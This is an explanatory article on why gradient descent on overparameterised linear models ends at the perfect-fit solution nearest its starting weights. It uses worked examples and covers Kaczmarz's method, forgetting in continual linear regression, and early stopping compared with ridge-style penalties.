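# Implicit Regularisation of Gradient Descent Toward Its Starting Weights, and What It Means for Forgetting

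## What choice does gradient descent face when many solutions fit the data?

Gradient descent trains almost every modern machine-learning model. It adjusts the model's weights, a list of numbers, to lower a loss function, which measures how far the model's predictions fall from the right answers on a set of training examples. It does this in small steps, each in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. If the examples outnumber the weights, there is usually a single best setting of the weights, and the only question is how long gradient descent takes to reach it. Large neural networks are often overparameterised, meaning they have many more weights than examples. A vast number of settings then reproduce the training data perfectly, and training ends at one of them even though the loss is the same at all of them.

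Implicit regularisation is a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the training procedure, not from any term in the loss. In the simplest models, gradient descent ends at exactly the solution nearest its starting weights among those that fit the data perfectly. A model that learns several tasks in a row starts each one from the weights the last one left, so this preference for nearby solutions also affects how much of the earlier learning survives.

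### A linear model and a gradient step

Most of the exact theory concerns linear models. In *A Toy Model*, a set of lecture notes on how neural networks train, Grosse advises checking whether any odd behaviour in a network also appears in linear regression, because there the question usually reduces to linear algebra.

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Suppose a model with weights w₁ and w₂ has one training example, with inputs 0.6 and 0.8 and a correct answer, or label, of 1. The prediction is 0.6·w₁ + 0.8·w₂, the error is the prediction minus 1, and the squared loss is the square of the error.

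Suppose both weights start at 0. The prediction is then 0 and the error is −1. A gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, because that input determines how strongly the weight affects the prediction:

new weight = old weight − η × error × input

(Strictly, the derivative of the squared loss has an extra factor of 2, which taking the steps on half the loss removes.) The learning rate η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.5, the weights move to 0.3 and 0.4, and the prediction rises to 0.5. Another step takes them to 0.45 and 0.6, with a prediction of 0.75. Each step halves the error, so training converges and the loss gets arbitrarily close to zero.

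In this example each step multiplies the error by 1 − η, because the squares of the two inputs add up to 1. A learning rate η of exactly 1 would remove the error in one step. Between 1 and 2, the prediction overshoots the target at every step, but by less each time. At 2 it overshoots by the same amount forever, and above 2 the error grows without limit. Grosse shows that with many examples the same thing happens separately along each of a set of perpendicular directions in the space of weights. Training converges if η stays below 2 divided by the curvature of the loss in the direction where it bends most sharply.

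### A line of perfect answers

The model fits its one example perfectly when

0.6·w₁ + 0.8·w₂ = 1

and this is one equation in two unknowns. The weights (0.6, 0.8) solve it. So do (1, 0.5), (3, −1) and (−1, 2), and so does every other point on the straight line through them. To move along the line, add any multiple of (0.8, −0.6) to the weights: the prediction changes by 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6, which is zero.

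All these settings fit the training example equally well, but they give different predictions for almost every other input. For a new input of (1, 0), the weights (0.6, 0.8) predict 0.6, the weights (3, −1) predict 3, and the weights (−1, 2) predict −1. We can't tell from the training example which prediction is right. Where gradient descent ends depends on where it starts. The run that started at (0, 0) converges to (0.6, 0.8), while a run that starts at (1, 0) converges to (1.24, 0.32).

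With more examples, put the inputs of each one in a row of a table of numbers, the matrix X, and put the labels in a list y. If there are n examples and d weights, a perfect fit means solving Xw = y, which is n equations in d unknowns. The squared loss becomes ‖Xw − y‖², the sum of the squared errors over all the examples, and the gradient step becomes

w ← w − η Xᵀ(Xw − y)

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged. If d is larger than n and no equation repeats what the others already imply, this system has infinitely many solutions whatever the labels are, sensible or not.

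The row space of X contains every weighted sum of the training inputs. The null space contains every direction v for which Xv = 0, so moving the weights along v doesn't change the training predictions. The two spaces are perpendicular and together span all d dimensions. In the small example, the row space is the line through (0.6, 0.8) and the null space is the line through (0.8, −0.6). A model with 1,000 weights and 100 examples has a row space of at most 100 dimensions and a null space of at least 900. Adding any vector from the null space to a perfect solution gives another perfect solution, and every perfect solution can be reached this way from any other.

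Every vector splits in exactly one way into a row-space part and a null-space part. Multiplying a vector by the matrix P = I − X⁺X keeps the null-space part and removes the row-space part. Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, which serves as a substitute when X has no ordinary inverse. In the small example, P maps (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48), which lies in the null space, and the remainder (0.36, 0.48) lies in the row space.

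### Explicit and implicit regularisation

The direct way to single out one solution is to add a penalty to the loss, such as (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖², where w₀ is the starting weights and λ is positive. This penalty raises the loss more for weights farther from w₀, and the penalised loss has exactly one minimum. This is explicit regularisation, because someone has written the preference into the loss and chosen, through λ, how much it counts against fitting the data. Weight decay, the more common penalty, measures distance from zero instead.

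Without a penalty, the loss is zero at every perfect solution, so it cannot distinguish between them. Curvature, a popular way to tell good minima from bad ones in neural networks, does not help either. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) point out in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that in a linear model it is identical at all the solutions. The choice therefore depends on the training procedure, which includes the starting weights, the learning rate, the number of steps and the update rule. Grosse gives this as one of the main reasons for studying the dynamics of training.

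The question attracted wide attention because of an experiment in the same 2016 paper. Zhang and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, after replacing all the labels with random ones. A version of the Inception network with about 1.6 million weights memorised the random labels, reaching 100% accuracy on them, but scored 9.78% on new pictures, about the same as guessing. Trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training set, and it scored 89.05% on new pictures. Without weight decay and random cropping of the images, the two forms of explicit regularisation in that test, it still scored 85.75%. Explicit regularisation mattered more on the much larger ImageNet collection, where removing it lowered top-1 accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, but that is still far above chance with a thousand classes.

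Some perfect fits to the true data must therefore generalise badly. A network with this much capacity could presumably also fit a training set that included the test pictures with wrong labels. Its weights would then fit the original training data perfectly but fail on the test. Ordinary training does not end at such weights. The puzzle predates 2016, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes, but the random-label result sharpened it and, according to *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), helped turn research toward the biases of the training process.

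Implicit regularisation toward small weights may explain only part of why a model generalises. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a linear-type model to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by taking the perfect solution with the smallest weights. Preprocessing the images cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%, even though the size of the weight vector rose from about 220 to 390. They called the small-weight explanation "a very small piece of the generalization story."

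### Several tasks in a row

Training can happen in stages. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pedestrian detector for a self-driving car that must work in several countries but can be trained in only one at a time. Engineers train the detector in the first country until it performs well, then move the car to the next and continue from the current weights. The task stays the same, but city streets, forest roads and deserts look very different, so the detector may no longer work in the first country after it has adapted to the third. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills in such a sequence. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989 in a small network that had learned the sums involving 1 and could no longer answer them after a single round of practice on the sums involving 2.

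In the linear version, a task is a dataset (X, y). The learner trains on M different tasks one at a time, without access to the others. The number of training rounds so far is k, which includes repeats and so can exceed M. Round t starts from the weights wₜ₋₁, trains on the data (Xₜ, yₜ), and ends with the weights wₜ.

Much of the theory assumes that the tasks are jointly realisable, which means that a single weight vector w* fits all of them exactly. In an example with two tasks and two weights, each task's exact solutions form a line, and the two lines cross at w*. The assumption excludes contradictory tasks, such as one that requires 0.6·w₁ + 0.8·w₂ = 1 and another that requires 0.6·w₁ + 0.8·w₂ = 2, where no method could learn the second without forgetting the first. When tasks are jointly realisable, any forgetting is avoidable in principle, which makes this the more interesting case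 to study. Evron and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for heavily overparameterised models, and for noiseless data whose labels follow a linear rule.

### What counts as forgetting

Forgetting is the loss of the current weights on the tasks seen so far, averaged over the rounds of training:

F(k) = (1/k) · ( ‖X₁wₖ − y₁‖² + … + ‖Xₖwₖ − yₖ‖² )

Evron and colleagues (2022) define forgetting as the average loss over the tasks seen so far, including the latest. If the model fits the latest task exactly, that task contributes zero, so after two tasks the forgetting is half the loss on the first.

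Some papers define forgetting slightly differently, as the rise in a task's loss since the model learned it, and so subtract ‖Xₜwₜ − yₜ‖² from each term in the sum. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) start from this definition in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, and so does *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* (2025). The difference usually doesn't matter for jointly realisable regression. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) gives both formulas, which coincide when training on each task runs until the fit is exact, because the subtracted term is then zero. Schliserman and Koren (2026) rely on the same fact in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, although they measure a task's loss as half the squared distance from the weights to that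 task's nearest perfect solution.

The two definitions of forgetting give different values when training stops short of a perfect fit, because of either a penalty or a step budget (a fixed number of gradient steps per task). Suppose that training on the small example stops when the prediction is 0.5, so that the loss is 0.25. If a later task happens to push the prediction up to 0.8, the loss drops to 0.04. The rise in loss is then −0.21, which counts as negative forgetting, while the task contributes 0.04 to the average loss. Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, find the negative values awkward for worst-case analysis and prefer the average loss on seen tasks, which can never fall below zero. They also bound the average loss over all M tasks, including those not yet seen. The two averages are typically close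 when tasks arrive in random order.

The papers also differ in smaller ways. Several put a factor of ½ in front of the squared loss, which halves every forgetting value. Evron and colleagues use T for the number of tasks, while Schliserman and Koren use it for the number of gradient steps. A consistent set of symbols follows.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X, y | the training inputs, one example per row, and their labels |
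| n, d | the number of examples and the number of weights |
| w | the weights; wₜ is the whole list at the end of round t (in the two-unknown example, w₁ and w₂ are single weights) |
| w₀ | the starting weights; for a later task, the weights that the task before it left |
| w* | a weight vector that fits every task exactly; where there are several, usually the one closest to zero |
| P | I − X⁺X, which keeps the null-space part of a vector and removes the row-space part |
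| η | the learning rate |
| λ | the strength of an explicit penalty, here usually (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖² |
| M | the number of distinct tasks |
| k | the number of tasks trained so far, counting repeats |

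## Why does gradient descent on a linear model end at the solution nearest its starting weights?

Every gradient step on a linear model changes the weights by a linear combination of the training inputs, so training leaves the part of the starting weights perpendicular to those inputs unchanged. Of all the solutions that fit the training data perfectly, gradient descent reaches the one closest to the starting weights. The proof mainly uses the form of the gradient step and the fact that the row space and the null space are perpendicular.

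### The proof

Each gradient step w ← w − ηXᵀ(Xw − y) changes w by a sum of the training inputs, each scaled by its error and by −η. Every step therefore lies in the row space of X, and so does the total change w − w₀, however long training runs.

Only one perfect solution differs from the starting weights w₀ by a vector in the row space of X. Suppose a and b are two such solutions. Both reproduce the labels, so X(a − b) = 0, which puts a − b in the null space. But a − b is also the difference between two row-space vectors, a − w₀ and b − w₀, so it lies in the row space too. The two spaces are perpendicular, so a − b is perpendicular to itself. Its length is therefore zero, and a = b.

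That point is

w∞ = w₀ + X⁺(y − Xw₀)

The final weights are w∞ = w₀ + X⁺(y − Xw₀). The bracket holds the corrections that the starting predictions need, and the pseudoinverse X⁺ turns them into the shortest change of weights that makes those corrections. This change always lies in the row space of X. When a perfect solution exists, XX⁺ leaves the bracket unchanged, so Xw∞ = Xw₀ + (y − Xw₀) = y and the final weights fit the data.

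Any other perfect solution has the form w∞ + v, with v in the null space. The route to it from w₀ has a row-space part, w∞ − w₀, and a null-space part, v, at right angles to each other. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

‖w∞ + v − w₀‖² = ‖w∞ − w₀‖² + ‖v‖²

which is larger than ‖w∞ − w₀‖² unless v is zero. So w∞ is the nearest perfect solution to the start.

Sutherland (2023) shows that training reaches w∞ in the lecture notes *Implicit Regularization*, by writing all the steps as one expression and splitting it by direction. The singular values of X measure how strongly the training inputs vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Along a direction with singular value σ, each step multiplies the remaining distance to w∞ by 1 − ησ². If the learning rate is below Grosse's limit, which here is 2/σ² for the largest σ, the distance shrinks to zero in every row-space direction. It shrinks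 slowly where σ is small, so a run that ends early can still be far from w∞ in those directions. In null-space directions σ is 0, so the factor is 1 and the weights don't change.

Sutherland states the limit in a rearranged form:

w∞ = Pw₀ + X⁺y

Here Pw₀ is the null-space part of the starting weights, and X⁺y is the minimum-norm solution, the shortest weight vector that fits the data. If training starts at zero, the first term vanishes and gradient descent ends at the minimum-norm solution. *Direction Matters* (2020) explains that machine-learning papers often call the effect a "minimum-norm bias" for this reason, though the accurate description is closeness to the initialisation. The formula also covers data that no weights can fit, such as two identical inputs with different labels. Gradient descent then ends at the weights closest to its starting point among those with the lowest possible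 squared loss.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) makes the argument for any loss whose derivative with respect to the prediction is zero only when the prediction equals the label. The gradient for one example is still a multiple of its input, so if training reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the same one as with the squared loss. The result changes for some common losses, which have no such endpoint, and for optimisers that take steps outside the row space.

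### A worked example

Take the single training example from before, with input x = (0.6, 0.8) and label 1, and start at w₀ = (2, 0). The prediction is 1.2, which is 0.2 too high. The input has length 1, so the shortest correction is 0.2 in the direction opposite to x:

w∞ = (2, 0) − 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.88, −0.16)

With a learning rate of 0.5, gradient descent passes through (1.94, −0.08) and (1.91, −0.12) on the way to its solution, which is 0.2 from the start. The minimum-norm solution (0.6, 0.8) also fits the example perfectly, but it is 1.61 from the start.

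The starting weights (2, 0) have a row-space part of (0.72, 0.96) and a null-space part of (1.28, −0.96). Training shrinks the row-space part to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves the null-space part unchanged. The final weights have length 1.89, compared with 1 for the minimum-norm solution, so gradient descent has no general preference for small weights.

### Nothing pulls the weights back

Gradient descent does not pull the weights back toward w₀ if something else moves them along the null space. Suppose that something shifts the trained weights from (1.88, −0.16) to (2.68, −0.76), a distance of 1 along the null-space direction. The prediction is still 1, so the error and the gradient are still zero, and more training will not undo the shift. Sutherland similarly points out that any part of the random noise in the gradients that falls in the null space stays in the weights unless later noise happens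 to cancel it.

An explicit penalty (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖² does act like a spring. After the same knock, gradient descent on the penalised loss would bring the weights back. It would also stop short of a perfect fit. With half the squared loss on the one example, the penalised minimum is

(2, 0) − (0.2/(1 + λ)) × (0.6, 0.8)

so the weights move by 0.1 when λ = 1 and by 0.198 when λ = 0.01. As λ approaches zero the minimum approaches (1.88, −0.16), where gradient descent ends without any penalty. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2024) describes the nearest-solution rule in this way, as the limit of a squared penalty whose strength goes to zero. The endpoints agree, but only the penalised loss has a gradient that points back to the start.

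### One example at a time

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from one example, or a few, at each step. With a single example, the step is a multiple of that example's input, so the weights again stay within w₀ plus the row space. If SGD reaches a perfect fit, its weights must equal the same w∞.

Azizan and Hassibi (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent*, give a short proof that also shows that it gets there. Let w be any perfect solution, and let e be the error on the example (xᵢ, yᵢ) before the step. Expanding the square gives

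‖w − w_new‖² = ‖w − w_old‖² − η(2 − η‖xᵢ‖²)e²

The last term does not depend on w, so each step reduces the squared distance to every perfect solution by the same amount. The solution that was nearest at the start is therefore still nearest at the end. In the worked example, the squared distance from the starting weights (2, 0) is 0.04 to (1.88, −0.16) and 2.6 to (0.6, 0.8). Training reduces both by 0.04, to 0 and 2.56.

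The same equation shows that the errors must go to zero. If η is below 2/‖xᵢ‖² for every example, each step with a nonzero error reduces the squared distance, and the total reduction cannot exceed the initial squared distance, which is finite. All of this requires that a perfect solution exists. Azizan and Hassibi point out that without one, SGD with a fixed learning rate cannot converge, because at any weights at least one example has a nonzero gradient.

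Setting η to 1/‖xᵢ‖² makes the prediction for the current example exactly right in one step:

w ← w + ((yᵢ − xᵢ·w)/‖xᵢ‖²) xᵢ

The Polish mathematician Stefan Kaczmarz published this method in 1937 for solving systems of linear equations. It takes one equation at a time and moves to the closest point that solves it, which is a perpendicular projection onto that equation's set of solutions. Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, call it the oldest published example of SGD, more than a decade older than the 1951 paper by Robbins and Monro that is usually credited. In 2009, Strohmer and Vershynin showed that choosing the equations at random, which Kaczmarz had not proposed, makes convergence reliable. In 2014, Needell, Srebro and Ward pointed out that the randomised method is an instance of SGD.

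For example, suppose the method is applied to two equations with three unknowns, w₁ = 1 and 0.6·w₁ + 0.8·w₂ = 1, starting from (0, 0, 5). Satisfying the first equation moves the weights to (1, 0, 5). The left side of the second is then 0.6, which is 0.4 too low, and correcting it gives (1.24, 0.32, 5). The first equation no longer holds, so the next step returns w₁ to 1, which leaves the second equation only 0.144 short. Each round cuts the shortfall to 36% of what it was, and the weights converge to (1, 0.5, 5). Taking the equations in the opposite order leads to the same point. The third weight appears in neither equation, so it stays at 5.

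Kunio Tanabe proved the general statement for Kaczmarz's method, as *Convergence rates of the Kaczmarz-Tanabe method for linear systems* (2022) recounts. When the equations have a solution, the method converges to the pseudoinverse solution plus the projection of the starting vector onto the null space. *Error estimates of Kaczmarz and randomized Kaczmarz methods* (2022) writes this limit in a form that matches Pw₀ + X⁺y term by term. Kaczmarz's method is popular for reconstructing images in computerised tomography, where the unknowns are the pixels. Starting from a blank image gives the minimum-norm image. With any other starting image, the result would keep whatever patterns in that image the measurements cannot detect.

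Users of the Kaczmarz method often multiply each step by a relaxation factor ω, which acts as the learning rate. *On spectral properties and fast initial convergence of the Kaczmarz method* (2026) notes that the limit is the same for any ω between 0 and 2, and that it is the minimum-norm solution only if the starting vector lies in the row space.

### What the untouched part costs on new data

The part of the weights that training leaves alone still affects predictions for new inputs. Suppose the labels contain no noise and come from a true weight vector w*, so that y = Xw*. Subtracting w* from the formula for w∞ gives

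w∞ − w* = P(w₀ − w*)

Training removes the row-space part of the initial error and keeps the null-space part. Now suppose that the inputs, old and new, are Gaussian, with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1. The expected squared error on a new input is then ‖w∞ − w*‖². Gaussian inputs of this kind have no preferred direction, so the row space of n random examples is equally likely to point any way. On average it contains a fraction n/d of the squared length of any fixed vector, and the null space contains the rest:

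expected error = (1 − n/d) ‖w₀ − w*‖²

With 20 examples and 100 weights, 80% of the initial error remains. If w* has length 1, a run that starts at zero ends with an expected error of 0.8. A run that starts at distance 0.5 from w* ends with 0.2, and one that starts at a vector of length 3 perpendicular to w* ends with 8. All three runs fit the 20 training examples perfectly.

Schaeffer, Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Divergence at the Interpolation Threshold*, use basic linear algebra to derive the error when the weights start at zero, and find the same term. They explain that it arises because n examples can vary in at most n directions, so training gives no information about the remaining d − n.

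Noisy labels add a different kind of error, which does not depend on where training starts. If each label contains independent noise of variance s², a perfect fit must reproduce the noise too. This adds X⁺ times the noise to the weights, and a standard calculation for Gaussian inputs puts its expected squared length at s²·n/(d − n − 1). For d = 100:

| Examples n | Share of the initial error that remains | Error added by noise, in units of s² |
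|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 0.25 |
| 50 | 50% | 1.02 |
| 80 | 20% | 4.21 |
| 95 | 5% | 23.75 |

More data reduces the error left over from the starting weights, while the error from noise grows as n approaches d. Schaeffer and colleagues trace this growth to small singular values. Noise along a direction with singular value σ is divided by σ when it enters the weights, and the smallest σ is usually tiny when n is close to d. They found a spike in test error near n = d on three real datasets (Californian house prices, diabetes and life expectancy). The spike disappeared when they replaced the labels with ones a linear model could fit exactly.

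### A conflicting claim about the starting weights

Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, agree that gradient descent without a penalty converges to the minimum-norm solution plus Pw₀, but they say that Pw₀ "does not influence predictive performance". If that were right, the three starting points above would all predict equally well.

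Their definition of risk does not explain the disagreement. They define it as the expected squared error on a fresh input from the training distribution, excluding the noise in the new label. This equals (w − w*)ᵀΣ(w − w*), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. When Σ is the identity, this is ‖w − w*‖², the same quantity as before. The claim would be true if they had counted only errors on the training inputs, because XP = 0.

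The difference comes from a limit in the proof. After t steps, the starting weights contribute w₀ᵀAᵗΣAᵗw₀ to the risk, where A = I − η(XᵀX/n + λI) and λ is the strength of a penalty that draws the weights toward zero. Stark and Steinberger argue that Aᵗ shrinks to zero as t grows. This holds when λ is positive, because each step multiplies the weights in an unseen direction by 1 − ηλ. Without a penalty that factor is 1, and Aᵗ tends to P when there are more weights than examples, as they state in an earlier remark. The starting weights' contribution then tends to w₀ᵀPΣPw₀, which is ‖Pw₀‖² when Σ is the identity. So their claim is wrong for gradient descent without a penalty in an overparameterised model, except where new inputs have no component along Pw₀.

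Suppose the true weights in the two-weight example are (0.6, 0.8). A run from zero ends exactly at those weights, while a run from (2, 0) ends at (1.88, −0.16). For a new input of (0.8, −0.6), the correct answer is 0, but the second run's weights give 1.6.

The rest of their analysis fits the formula for the remaining error. They treat the true weights as random, with mean zero and expected squared length τ², and find that starting at zero leaves an error of τ²/d in each unseen direction. With d − n such directions and Σ equal to the identity, the total is (1 − n/d)τ². One of their simulations has 1,000 weights, 500 examples and τ² = 4, so unseen directions contribute an error of 2. Starting weights of squared length 4 would add another 2 on average. Their main recommendation, an explicit penalty tuned to the noise level, still holds despite the mistake, because a positive λ removes the influence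 of the starting weights over time.

### Where the result came from, and its use now

Machine learning researchers usually credit the result to Zhang and colleagues (2016) and Gunasekar and colleagues (2018). Azizan and Hassibi trace the idea behind their own proof to the 1990s, when robust control engineers studied the same update as a filter for noisy signals and asked how badly it could perform under the worst possible noise. The equation that answered their question also determines which perfect solution SGD finds.

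Textbooks now use linear regression as the standard first example of implicit regularisation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, uses it as the running example in its chapter on the subject before turning to models with other biases.

Continual learning, the study of training on one task after another, relies on the theorem most directly. Evron and colleagues assume that training on each task runs to convergence, which lets them replace the whole run with one formula:

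wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + Xₜ⁺(yₜ − Xₜwₜ₋₁)

This is the nearest-solution formula with wₜ₋₁ as the starting weights. Evron and colleagues note that for a task with one example, it is exactly a Kaczmarz step. For a task with several, it is a step of the block Kaczmarz method, which solves a group of equations at once. *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* warns that when labels are noisy, assuming a perfect fit can give too much weight to the newest data and too little to what the model learned earlier.

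Researchers have also begun to find versions of the result outside linear regression. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) studies a network that learns to imitate another from noiseless examples, using each example once. The network converges to the zero-error solution closest to its starting weights in Euclidean distance. In simulations, a formula based on the starting weights accurately predicted where training from those weights would end, and runs from other random starts ended at different zero-error solutions. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) studies training that starts from pretrained weights, in a model where the endpoint minimises a function that depends on the starting weights but isn't Euclidean distance.

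## What does stopping early do?

Gradient descent reaches the nearest perfect solution w∞ only in the limit of endless training. A real run stops after finitely many steps, often because the error on held-out data has begun to rise, so the weights end up only part of the way from w₀ to w∞.

### How far the weights get in each direction

Since each step multiplies the remaining distance to w∞ along a direction with singular value σ by 1 − ησ², the fraction of the gap that has closed after N steps is

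f = 1 − (1 − ησ²)ᴺ

For small steps, f depends almost entirely on the product t = ηN, the training time. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps changes little, and as the steps shrink toward zero the fraction approaches

f = 1 − exp(−tσ²)

This limit, in which the weights move continuously, is called gradient flow. Both formulas hold from any starting weights. Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024), in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, also cover learning rates that change during training. The remaining fraction is then the product of 1 − ησ² over all steps, using each step's η.

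For example, a model might have three weights, all starting at 2, and two training examples. The first example has input (1, 0, 0) and label 1, and the second has input (0, 0.316, 0) and label 0.316. A perfect fit needs the first two weights to equal 1, and the third weight affects neither prediction. The values of σ² for the three weights are 1, about 0.1 and 0. At t = 10 the weights are (1.00, 1.37, 2). The second weight moves more slowly because its input is small. An error in that weight causes only a small prediction error, which the gradient then multiplies by the small input. The first weight covers 99% of the distance from 2 to 1 by t = 4.6, and the second by t = 46.

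### The same start with an explicit penalty

The penalised loss ½‖Xw − y‖² + (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖² splits along the same directions. Let c be the position of the weights along one of them, c₀ the start and a the position that fits the data. Setting the derivative to zero gives σ²(c − a) + λ(c − c₀) = 0, and so

c = c₀ + (σ²/(σ² + λ)) · (a − c₀)

The penalty therefore closes a fraction σ²/(σ² + λ) of the gap. When w₀ is zero, this method is known as ridge regression. Setting λ = 1/t makes the two methods comparable, because both fractions then depend only on tσ². For t = 10 they are:

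| σ² | Gradient flow, t = 10 | 20 steps with η = 0.5 | Penalty, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient flow is always further along than the penalty, by a factor of at most 1.30, reached when tσ² is about 1.8. To help explain this gap, suppose gradient flow stops at a random time drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ. Its average endpoint is then exactly the penalised solution, an identity that *Ridge Regression from Poisson Resetting* (Jolakoski, 2026) traces to earlier work by Tibshirani. The penalised solution is therefore an average over many short runs and a few long ones. Because progress slows as a run goes on, the long runs gain less than the short ones lose, so the average falls behind a single run of average length.

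Gradient flow also solves a penalised problem exactly if each direction has a penalty of its own. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, give the strength as

λ(σ) = σ²/(exp(tσ²) − 1)

At t = 10 the equivalent penalty is 0.00005 for σ² = 1 and 0.058 for σ² = 0.1, and it approaches 1/t = 0.1 as σ² goes to zero. Stopping early acts like a penalty on distance from the starting weights that is close to zero in the directions the data covers well. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that estimated the penalty implied by stopping a least-squares run after 500 steps. Solving the problem with that penalty gave the same weights. Sonthalia and colleagues extend the equivalence to any learning-rate schedule, and note that a learning rate large enough to overshoot can correspond to a negative penalty,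 which rewards distance from the start.

In a sequence of tasks, limiting the number of training steps on each task should then work much like penalising movement away from the previous task's weights. *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (Karpel and Soudry, 2026) compares the two over many tasks.

### The error of the start against the noise in the labels

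Suppose that the labels come from true weights w* plus independent noise of variance s². Let g be the distance between w₀ and w* along one direction. Noise shifts the solution in that direction by an amount with variance s²/σ². After training has closed a fraction f of the gap, the expected squared error is

(1 − f)²g² + f²s²/σ²

The first term is the error remaining from the starting weights, which shrinks during training. The second is the noise the weights have absorbed, which grows. Stopping early keeps the weights near their starting values in the directions that the data covers weakly, where noise does the most damage.

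The table adds up this error over four directions, with σ² equal to 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0, and with noise variance 0.1.

| Squared error of the start, per direction | No training | Stop at t = 10 | Train to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 11.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.54 | 12.1 |
| 100 | 400 | 196 | 111 |

If the starting weights are very good, any substantial training does harm, because the noise in the labels outweighs the error in the weights. If the starting weights are very bad, stopping at t = 10 is worse than training to convergence, because most of the original error remains in the weak directions. If the labels contain no noise, the second term is zero and stopping early can only increase the error.

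### The 1.69 bound

Ali and colleagues proved that early stopping is never much worse than the matching penalty. Define the risk as the expected squared distance from the true weights. For every training time t,

risk of gradient flow at time t ≤ 1.6862 × risk of ridge regression with λ = 1/t

The theorem holds for any fixed input matrix X, with more weights than examples or fewer, and for any true weights w*. The label noise must have mean zero and equal variance, and must be uncorrelated between labels. The theorem assumes that training starts at zero, but it also holds for other starting weights w₀ if both methods use w₀ in place of zero, with w* − w₀ replacing w* and y − Xw₀ replacing y, and if w₀ does not depend on the noise in these labels. It also applies approximately to ordinary gradient descent if the steps are small enough.

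In each direction, the proof compares the error left from the start and the error from noise. Gradient flow leaves a fraction exp(−x) of the start's error, where x = tσ², and the penalty leaves 1/(1 + x), which is at least as large. Gradient flow closes at most 1.2985 times as much of the gap as the penalty does, so it picks up at most 1.2985² = 1.6862 times as much noise variance. Each of gradient flow's error terms is therefore at most 1.6862 times the penalty's, and so is their sum.

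In practice the two methods are usually closer than this. In a simulation by Ali and colleagues with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, the largest ratio over all training times was 1.22. When they tuned both methods, the ratio was 1.0036. They also proved that if the true weights are random with no preferred direction, the ratio under optimal tuning cannot exceed 1.2147.

They could extend the bound to predictions on new inputs only under that same assumption about the true weights, and said it was unclear whether the extended bound held in general. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) showed that it does, up to a constant that can be larger than 1.69. The proof needs conditions that the original bound did not, including inputs built from independent components without heavy tails, and a limit on how strong the signal is relative to the noise.

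Other papers go beyond full-batch gradient flow or squared loss. *The Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Flow for Least Squares* (2020) bounds how much higher the risk of a continuous version of SGD can be than that of ridge regression. In a numerical example, its best stopping point had 1.0032 times the risk of the best penalty and took less time to compute. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (Paik, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers any smooth convex loss, meaning one that is bowl-shaped and has no sharp corners. After N steps, the loss plus (λ/4)‖w − w₀‖² is no higher than the lowest possible value of the loss plus λ‖w − w₀‖², where λ = 1/(ηN). This result is looser than the one for squared loss because the two sides weight the distance differently. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized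 Logistic Regression* (2025) also compares the gradient descent and penalty paths for smooth convex losses.

### When a tuned penalty wins, and when it loses

The 1.69 bound limits how much worse early stopping can be than the penalty, but not how much better. Without noise, at σ² = 1 and t = 10, the penalty leaves 1/11 of the starting gap, while gradient flow leaves about 1/22,000. A smaller λ would reduce what the penalty leaves, but it would also let in more noise from the weak directions.

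Which method wins depends on how the error of the starting weights is spread over the directions. Minimising the error formula above gives the best fraction to close in each one:

f = σ²/(σ² + s²/g²)

A penalty of λ = s²/g² achieves exactly this. If g is the same in every direction, a single λ is optimal in all of them. Gradient flow closes the gap along a differently shaped curve, so no single stopping time is optimal in every direction.

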